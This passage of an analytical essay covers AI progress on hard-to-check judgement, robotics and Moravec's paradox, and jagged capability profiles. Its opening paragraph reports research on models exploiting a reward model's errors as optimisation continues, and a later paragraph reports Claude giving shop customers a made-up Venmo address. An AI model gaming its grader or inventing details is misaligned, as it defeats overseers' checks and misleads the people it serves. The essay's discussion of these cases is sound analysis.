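The main model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this at OpenAI by using one large reward model in place of human opinion and training other graders on its choices. As they optimised answers for the trained graders, the large model's scores for those answers rose and then fell, while the graders' own scores kept rising. The problem was less severe with bigger graders. METR's philosophy task is relevant because a model that scores arguments worse than people do would pass its errors on to any model it trained.

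Detailed rubrics make grading easier, and Epoch AI's show that experts can split much of a judgement task into separate questions that developers can train models on. But the expert who writes the rubric must know in advance what will matter. After Astra's mistake, someone could add an item about token budgets. The next experiment might still go wrong because the prompt contained the answer or two columns of data were mislabelled. The expert is in much the same position as the designer who has written a frame axiom for colour and then thinks of the pot of paint.

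Human experts also disagree, so a perfect standard is neither attainable nor necessary. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review nearly 900 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so they did share a standard, but a weak one.

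A weak standard can still be good enough for training if the experts' errors are independent. If each expert picks the better of two research plans 65% of the time, a majority of nine will pick it 83% of the time. Majority voting fails if the experts share a mistake, such as a preference for fashionable topics, because a larger panel would only repeat it. It is also slow, since nine experts might need an hour each to compare two plans, while a program can check code in seconds.

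### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Developers would need far fewer expert opinions if models acquired judgement as a by-product of training on mathematics and code. Training on proofs could plausibly have this effect. Lean can check a finished proof, but a model searching for one has to judge which approach is promising and when to abandon it. Rewarding finished proofs therefore indirectly rewards good choices during the search, and those choices may resemble the ones researchers make in other fields.

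Direct evidence is scarce. One early comparison is between o1-preview and GPT-4o, which probably differed mainly in their later training, since the full o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it reported that people strongly preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4o's in programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not in some writing tasks. This suggests that the gains carried over only partly. However, o1-preview was a very early reasoning model, and people's preferences about writing don't measure how well a model chooses research questions.

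Newer evidence is more favourable to the optimists. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test by Anthropic based on real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. If the judges were good, models are already competitive at one kind of research judgement, though a fairly narrow one, because a researcher had already chosen the question and brought the work to that point. A proposed step may also look better than it turns out to be.

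Neither Anthropic's result nor the rise in METR's evaluation-design scores shows where the improvement came from. Developers train models on checkable tasks, human ratings and new text in the same period, and any of these could have helped. To test whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement on other tasks, a developer could take two copies of one model and train only one further on mathematics and code. Experts would then compare the copies' research plans without knowing which copy wrote which, and later see how the plans worked out. If the copy with further training did clearly better, the lack of automatic checkers would be much less worrying.

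### How closely this resembles the frame problem

Judgement where success cannot be checked meets the second test, that demonstrations hide the difficulty, better than any earlier candidate. A robot in a microworld had few irrelevant facts to ignore. Similarly, a model given a benchmark task is spared much of the judgement, because someone has already decided what the problem is and what counts as solving it.

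Optimists are aware of the problem, which METR and OpenAI both discuss, but they may allow too little time for it. OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" in September and aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, about 18 months later. If the new system is to choose its own questions, the plan depends on a skill that OpenAI's published success rates barely measure. McCarthy was similarly confident that he could start with a small example and add complexity later.

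The difficulty plausibly gets worse as the domain widens, because more considerations could matter and fewer experts can weigh them all. A developer who relies on rubrics would also need new ones for each field. But no one has measured this increase in difficulty, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The comparison with the frame problem is weakest on the fourth test. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in a year, and developers apparently didn't have to abandon language models to achieve this. The evidence is limited to one year of progress on a task scored by a single organisation, and the remaining step from borderline to useful work may be the hard one. If models' evaluation designs stayed borderline for several generations while their coding kept improving, the obstacle would look more like a problem of method.

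## Physical skill and Moravec's paradox

Housework, unlike planning research, has results that are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a plate is in the dishwasher rack. Machines are still bad at housework. In November 2026, the month in which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, no leading language model could reliably load a dish into a simulated dishwasher.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard for machines. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

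Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Large parts of the human brain carry what he called a billion years of experience in sensing the world and surviving in it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. They notice the effort it takes and conclude that the task itself is hard, but they catch a ball without noticing any effort.

### Narayanan's criticism

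Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, rated by how hard they are for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them, and ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

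Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if we drop the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

That is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it doesn't explain away the surprise behind it. Researchers in the 1960s badly underestimated how hard vision would be, and choosing different examples afterwards wouldn't change that.

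Narayanan also thinks the paradox predicts little. Vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the necessary ideas already existed when Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not yet run them on fast graphics chips. Narayanan warns that the same argument may now give false comfort to people who expect robotics to stay hard and so see no need to prepare for its effects on jobs.

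His last objection is to the evolutionary explanation. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks, but these programs reasoned well only when they were given complete rules. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which Moravec's followers classify as hard, so reasoning in general was never easy for machines.

### Whether language models fit the paradox

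Language models fit Moravec's paradox badly. Everyday conversation was one of the things machines could not do, but language models learned it before they learned reliable arithmetic. GPT-4 could chat about almost anything but often failed at three-digit multiplication, which a pocket calculator always gets right. Neither a skill's difficulty for people nor its evolutionary age would have predicted that order.

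A better predictor may be how much usable data there is. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models to control robots, proposes this reading in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). People have filled the web with text, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving one's arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it but can't put it into words. On this view, language became easy because so much text was available, and movement should become easier as companies record more of it.

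The company sells the remedy it recommends, but its explanation fits the known cases better than Moravec's does. The explanation leaves open why children need so much less data, which is the general question of sample efficiency.

### How robots learn to move

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text. People then steer robots through many tasks by remote control, while software records what the cameras saw and how the robot moved. In a simple version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

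Σ ‖aₜ − π(oₜ, l)‖²

where aₜ is the movement the human operator chose at moment t, and π(oₜ, l) is the movement the model would choose given the images oₜ and the instruction l. The model learns to copy the operator. If it drifts a little, it may reach a position that no operator was ever in, where it has nothing to copy.

Many humanoid robots divide the work between two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reasoning model plans the steps of a chore and a vision-language-action model turns each step into low-level commands.

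Walking improved by a different method. Developers let a simulated robot fall over many times and use reinforcement learning to reward it for staying upright. The improvement also required better motors. The MIT engineer Sangbae Kim told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026) that researchers had tried reinforcement learning earlier, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever they made a mistake. His springier electric motors survive the impact.

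A third approach, letting a general-purpose language model control the robot, became practical in autumn 2026. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra control of a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good.

### Data, force and hardware

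Recordings of robots are scarce because a person has to steer the robot for every minute recorded. Video of people at work is plentiful but contains much less information. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who points out that a flat video doesn't show a person's detailed motions and that reconstructing them in three dimensions is very hard. Simulated data is easy to produce, but a robot that succeeds in simulation may fail when it encounters real friction, soft materials or odd lighting.

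More recordings would not necessarily teach a robot how hard to press. Suppose a robot arm has to write on a whiteboard. Engineers have known for over 40 years how to do this by programming the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber were attached to it:

force = k × (target position − actual position) − d × speed

Here k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and d is the strength of the damping. If the arm is at rest and its target is one centimetre too deep, a spring with k = 10,000 newtons per metre presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, and crushes the pen. With k = 100, it presses with one newton, which doesn't damage the pen. The engineer therefore makes the spring soft towards the board and stiff along it. Choosing these stiffnesses takes detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, so the method is hard to extend to a whole kitchen.

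Vision-language-action models mostly learn positions and leave force to the motors. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team had been surprised by how much this approach could do, but that even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough. One workaround is to move slowly, which is partly why the humanoid robot Atlas handles car parts very slowly even though it dances gracefully.

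Roboticists disagree about whether robot hardware is good enough. Russ Tedrake of MIT says that people who blame the hardware are making excuses, because today's robots are very capable when a person steers them. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, says no one has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Both may be right, since a robot hand can work well for an afternoon under human control and still wear out too soon for a factory.

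### Brooks on touch

Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, plan to train them largely on video of people doing things with their hands. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that this would fail because it collects the wrong data.

The companies are encouraged by how well machines have learned speech recognition, image labelling and language from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form:

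- Speech programs cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs.
- Image programs used convolutional networks, which recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture.
- Language models receive text as tokens, which reflect how words are built.

Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

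Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They train a policy, which maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. People instead seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

The comparison with speech and images is the weaker part of this argument. Later transformer-based image models have much less built-in structure than convolutional networks and do as well or better with enough data. The match experiment is more persuasive, but the woman did light the match. She had learned the skill with feeling in her fingertips and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, so the result can't show whether a robot could learn it without touch. It does suggest that as touch gets worse, a task becomes slow and error-prone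 before it becomes impossible.

Robots soon met part of Brooks's challenge. He had cited fifteen chores as evidence of what robots couldn't do. His colleague Benjie Holson had proposed them as an Olympics for humanoids, and an eight-year-old could do all of them. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done the hardest chore in three of Holson's five categories and the second hardest in the other two. They went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. The hardest chore in one of the other two categories was impossible because the robot's gripper didn't fit inside a shirt sleeve. The hardest in the other, peeling an orange, required a metal tool that the rules didn't allow.

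This is stronger evidence against the title of Brooks's essay than against his forecast, because a robot that can do a chore about half the time is still far from one that a customer would pay for.

### Results from December 2025 to November 2026

| System | Task and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's model (December 2025) | Household chores, with separate training for each | 52% on average |
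| Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) | Humanoid unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) | The same robot screwing one in | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November 2026) | Humanoid sorting car parts on factory lines | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Two-armed robots, 16 tasks, 30 attempts each | 41% on average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Simulated humanoid, 10 tasks, 10 new scenes each | 61% |

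Physical Intelligence trained its model on less than nine hours of extra data for most chores, and the robots got 72% of the way through a chore on average. The company gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model that had never been trained on robot data. That model completed none of the chores and got 9% of the way on average, so the first model's earlier training on other robot tasks evidently helped.

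Google DeepMind released two robot models in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the first in July. That model closed a ziplock bag 40% of the time and picked things up from the floor 46%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The light bulb results are the most revealing, because unscrewing a bulb mainly takes turning, whereas screwing one in means lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel.

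*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks. The Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives examples of the improvement over the earlier model: from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

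The 96% figure comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%.

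Even a true rate of 96% may be too low for a factory. If the rate is per bracket and the robot handles one bracket a minute, it makes about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift that somebody has to find and correct.

### Language models in control of robots

The most surprising results came from models that were not designed to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had leading models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

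GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked to its goal every time. Astra also never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, but it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

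This pattern fits Moravec's paradox. The models did best on tasks like using the abacus, where the movement was simple and the hard part was working out what to do. They did worst at handling soft clothes and fitting dishes into a rack, though these tasks require little thought.

Real robots gave similar results. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed machines, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt. There had been 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. XDOF expects that models will soon do too well on the test for it to distinguish between them.

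Specialised robot models may be losing their lead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its robot control index, ahead of every system built for that purpose. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. But the robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

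Less than a year earlier, Physical Intelligence had concluded from its comparison that large-scale training on robots was essential for its result. This now looks doubtful as a general rule. The two cases differ, though, because the company's ordinary model could only imitate demonstrations, while the newer models in Artificial Analysis' test could write code, see what happened and revise it.

These results also partly weaken Yann LeCun's case against language models as a route to physical skill. After five practice sessions, Astra could play a toy piano in an unfamiliar room. But none of the models learned to put a shirt into a washing machine, which a person can do without practice.

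### Prepared and unfamiliar settings

In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their companies' best-known humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved. Yet Physical Intelligence's robot had gone through a self-closing door three months earlier.

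The answers are compatible because that robot had trained for its particular door. A robot that meets doors in a hundred buildings has to cope with heavy doors, sticky doors, round knobs and people coming the other way. Hurst and Kuindersma spoke before the rapid gains of the autumn, so their answers may be somewhat out of date, but none of the newer results comes from tests of doors or stairs across many real buildings.

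The test settings differed a good deal in how much was new to the robot. At Mercedes-Benz, the robot handled the same kind of part in the same kind of bin all day. Artificial Analysis changed the rooms but let the models practise the task. In a home, both the objects and the requests may be new, and the robot may be standing next to a child. None of the success rates above comes from a real home that the robot had never seen.

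Self-driving cars show how long it can take to move from a prepared setting to an open one. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and driverless cars have only recently become common enough for people to campaign for bans. Driving is easier than handling objects in one respect, because a car has to avoid touching anything but the road. Homes also vary far more than highways, according to Scientific American.

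Household robots also need to be very reliable. A robot that does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 96% of them gets through only 44% of days without a failure. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 50 days, which is acceptable if the failure is a dropped sock but not if it is a dropped kettle of boiling water.

### An obstacle famous for decades

Moravec's paradox is well known, but some optimists don't allow for it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were a few years away. Brooks reports that investors who expected humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years asked why his company built wheeled robots. People seem able to name a difficulty and still underestimate how long it will take to overcome, as McCarthy did with common sense. But anyone who relied on the paradox to predict slow progress in autumn 2026 was wrong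 too.

Videos of robots make physical tasks look easier than they are. A robot that dances or does parkour touches little except the floor, so viewers can't tell whether it could find a shirt in a full gym bag. A video of a single chore doesn't show how many attempts failed, or whether the robot could do the same chore in another home.

How much harder the problem gets in a wider domain depends mostly on how well practice on one task transfers to others. At nine hours per chore, collecting data for 1,000 chores would take 9,000 hours, or about four and a half years of work for one person, which a company could easily afford. But if each chore involved 50 kinds of object in 20 kinds of room, and each combination needed its own data, the total would be nine million hours. The same kind of multiplication produced the long list of frame axioms. Physical Intelligence's comparison suggests that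 practice on some tasks greatly reduces the data needed for others, so the true figure is probably far below nine million hours.

Roboticists disagree about whether the method has to change. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the vision-language-action design is "doomed to fail" and wants models that learn about force and acceleration from the start. Tedrake favours larger models and much more data. Kuindersma thinks useful humanoids will have to control force directly, which could mean new sensors and training methods or just an addition to existing ones.

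Earlier progress supports both sides. Vision and walking improved after changes of method, but the gains of autumn 2026 came from steadily improving general language models. Tasks that depend on touch could help settle the question. If new models learn to load laundry and screw in bulbs on robots with the same sensors, touch was less important than Brooks thought. If success rates on those tasks stay near their present levels while other tasks approach 100%, he was probably right that the robots need a kind of data that nobody yet knows how to collect.

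## What uneven abilities say about a missing ingredient

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but none of the language models that Artificial Analysis tested that month could get laundry into a simulated washing machine. This is an extreme case of a jagged profile, in which abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that seem no harder. At least three explanations predict such a profile. One is that the models are missing something, which critics often infer because a person who could do such mathematics could surely load a washing machine.

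### Where the idea came from and how to measure it

In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick recalls how he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023. The term describes how AI did some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, with little relation to how hard people found it. In their study of 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it finished about 12% more work, and the quality was about 40% higher. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

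Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives a stranger example, in which Claude ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Claude sometimes gave customers a made-up Venmo address for payment. It also started selling metal cubes without checking their cost, and lost money on them.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure such unevenness. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average:

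z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of z across all tasks, with z capped at 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't dominate the result. A model that is equally far above people at every task has a J of zero.

The worked example has only two tasks, so J is half the difference between their z values. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in a mathematics contest where human entrants average 6.24, which gives a z of 1.99. It scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, against a human average of 64.2%, for a z of −1.02. Its J was therefore 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z values of 2.29 and 0.47, which gives a J of 0.91. By this measure, the newer model was more capable and less jagged.

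Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and J depends heavily on the choice of tests. The mathematics average comes from strong students who qualified for the contest. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably reach the cap of 3, and J would be about 2.0 and 1.3. Even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because the maximum score is further above the human average on one test than on the other.

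*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a deeper problem with the scale. Equal steps in a score need not be equal steps in ability. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 90% on one task and from 90% to 99% on another. In percentage points, the gap between the tasks shrinks from 40 to 9. But the odds of success on the second task rise from 9 times the odds on the first to 11 times, so on that scale the gap grows. A claim that models are becoming more or less jagged may therefore depend on the scale used.

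### A score based on ten human abilities

The best-known attempt to map the whole profile is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points:

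| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extending and reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
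| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained were for seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do in these tests. Three domains did not improve, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Christian Henning cited that score when he argued against confident timelines. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They argue that long context windows and search tools hide the weakness without removing it, and call such workarounds "capability contortions".

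In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. Current models would certainly do better on some parts. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, but the best models now do this very well in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Long-term memory storage is harder to rescore. One sample question asks the model to recall a grocery list, and another asks what topic came up yesterday. An agent that keeps notes can answer both. The zero is out of date if notes count as memory, but it probably still stands for the leading models if memory requires a change to the model's weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves such choices about memory to the evaluator, along with how to adapt the human tests, weight the domains and combine the scores.

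Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A model could score 90% with no long-term memory and still be severely impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses, and varies an exponent p that controls how far they can. The usual formula for such an average is

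((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is a domain score between 0 and 1. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. If p is one half, GPT-5 gets 49% and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 15%. As p approaches zero, so do both scores, because each model has at least one domain at zero. The right value of p depends on whether a strength can stand in for a weakness in the work at hand, and that differs from job to job.

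### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons can be compared across domains without a list of human abilities. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them for nine benchmarks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

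The 50-fold gap between computer use and programming is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would reach any given horizon just under two years after programming, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. If both fields kept growing at that rate, the gap would stay 50-fold, but both would eventually pass any fixed standard. By contrast, the gap between self-driving and a field that doubles every four months grows about fivefold each year.

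These figures are rough because METR had only overall scores for several benchmarks and had to assume that success falls with task length as it does on METR's own tasks. The gaps are still much larger than the usual error in its main horizon estimates, which METR (2026) puts at about a factor of two in each direction. The method didn't work on video questions, where length had little to do with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

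The choice of fields is a bigger limitation. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills of managers and nurses, and they are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Why benchmark scores move together

Models' abilities are uneven, but they tend to improve together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

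This is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise a model in one number. The statistical model behind it, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

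Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what this number leaves out. One component, which rises with scores on every benchmark, captures about half the variation in scores. A second component is higher for models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

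Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Newer models would be better at everything in either world. If release date explained 70% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated skills, their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.7. Epoch AI warns that scores on benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to correlate for this reason.

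The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world because it matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, but it is only borderline significant. WeirdML provides some evidence for the deep world, since it counts about as much towards the first component as famous tests of science and coding do, even though developers have not focused on its set-up.

Correlations between test scores can't reveal an ingredient that every model lacks, because they depend on differences between models. If no model could learn on the job, they would all score zero on a test of it, and that test would add nothing to the analysis. Scores can therefore be strongly correlated even if there is a large gap between models and people.

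### What the three explanations predict

| Explanation of the jagged profile | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | Related failures persist as models grow | The failures disappear one by one, with no common cause |
| Uneven training effort | A gap closes once developers train for it | Heavy training on a skill achieves little |
| Human yardstick | Unevenness remains but stops mattering for many tasks | The same weakness keeps preventing models from doing whole jobs |

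The first two explanations are less distinct than they look, because uneven effort produces uneven abilities only if training on one skill does little for others. In a simple model, let τ be the share of training that carries over to every skill:

ability at a skill = (1 − τ) × effort on that skill + τ × average effort on all skills

The spread in abilities is (1 − τ) times the spread in effort, where τ is the share of training that carries over. If everything carries over, the profile of abilities is flat, however uneven the training was. A model whose abilities have a spread of 10 could have had a spread in effort of 20 with half of the training carrying over, or 100 with nine tenths carrying over. The first model generalises much worse than the second, and poor generalisation is Sutskever's complaint about language models, but the two profiles look the same. Outsiders can't tell them apart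 because AI companies don't publish how much they train for each skill.

### Gaps that closed and gaps that lasted

Visual puzzles were long a standard example of something easy for people but hard for language models. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the score on ARC-AGI-2 tripled from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months.

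This counts against the idea that language models lacked some capacity that such puzzles require. It fits better with the idea that developers put more effort into training models in some areas than in others. Chollet and colleagues had already concluded in January 2026 that models reasoned well only in areas where their knowledge was good enough. Developers can extend that knowledge by training models on more areas.

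The way the software handled memory also changed, and this made more difference than how long the model thought. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored at least 96.7% when its reasoning was kept between moves, even when it was set to do little or no extra thinking. With only its own notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such memory settings as fair if they were not developed for the test and are open to every user.

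If poor memory within a task causes many failures, the same remedy should help with other tasks, and to some extent it does. In Continual Learning Bench, GPT-5.4 learned much more with its full history than with a notepad. But the best system there also kept its full history and learned almost nothing about poker or software bugs, so memory of this kind can't be the only thing missing.

Language models' persistent trouble with false statements was a misleading sign of a missing ingredient. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of 4 points for avoiding such statements in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, despite more than two years of progress between them, so a critic could reasonably have thought an ingredient was missing. But by autumn 2026, leading models' rates of guessing when they didn't know an answer ranged from 4% to 59%. Models that all lacked the same capacity should do about equally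 badly, so this wide range suggests that developers have trained against guessing to different degrees.

Models' weakness at learning on the job fits the prediction of a missing ingredient better than any other case. The weakness lasted through several generations of models, and similar failures appear in quite different tests. For example, agents hold on to early mistakes both when they forecast sales and when they play unfamiliar games. But developers have mostly trained models on separate tasks, so uneven training effort would also explain these failures. Better notes have recently brought real but small gains, which are consistent with either explanation.

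Weak judgement is just as ambiguous. Models may lag there because they get little useful practice on work that programs can't mark, or because practice wouldn't be enough. Robots are a slightly clearer case, because general language models quickly got better at controlling them in autumn 2026, although nobody had designed those models for robots. If OpenAI didn't train its models to control robots either, the gains are good evidence that skills carry over and that developers won't have to train for each one separately.

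### When unevenness stops mattering

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People's abilities are uneven too, but a model scores as smooth on the index if its strengths and weaknesses match theirs. A test built around what language models do well would make people look jagged, because a typical adult can drive through heavy rain but can't read a 500-page contract in a minute or write in 50 languages.

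Some of the gaps in Hendrycks and colleagues' table seem to be of this kind. GPT-5 got no points for reaction time or for drawing circles quickly with a mouse. An agent can usually send commands straight to a program, so neither skill matters much for office work unless the software can only be used by clicking buttons. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks in METR's comparison, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for about 75% of the failures that its designers examined. The weakness mattered there because the programs were built for people, and it would matter less if companies let agents send commands directly.

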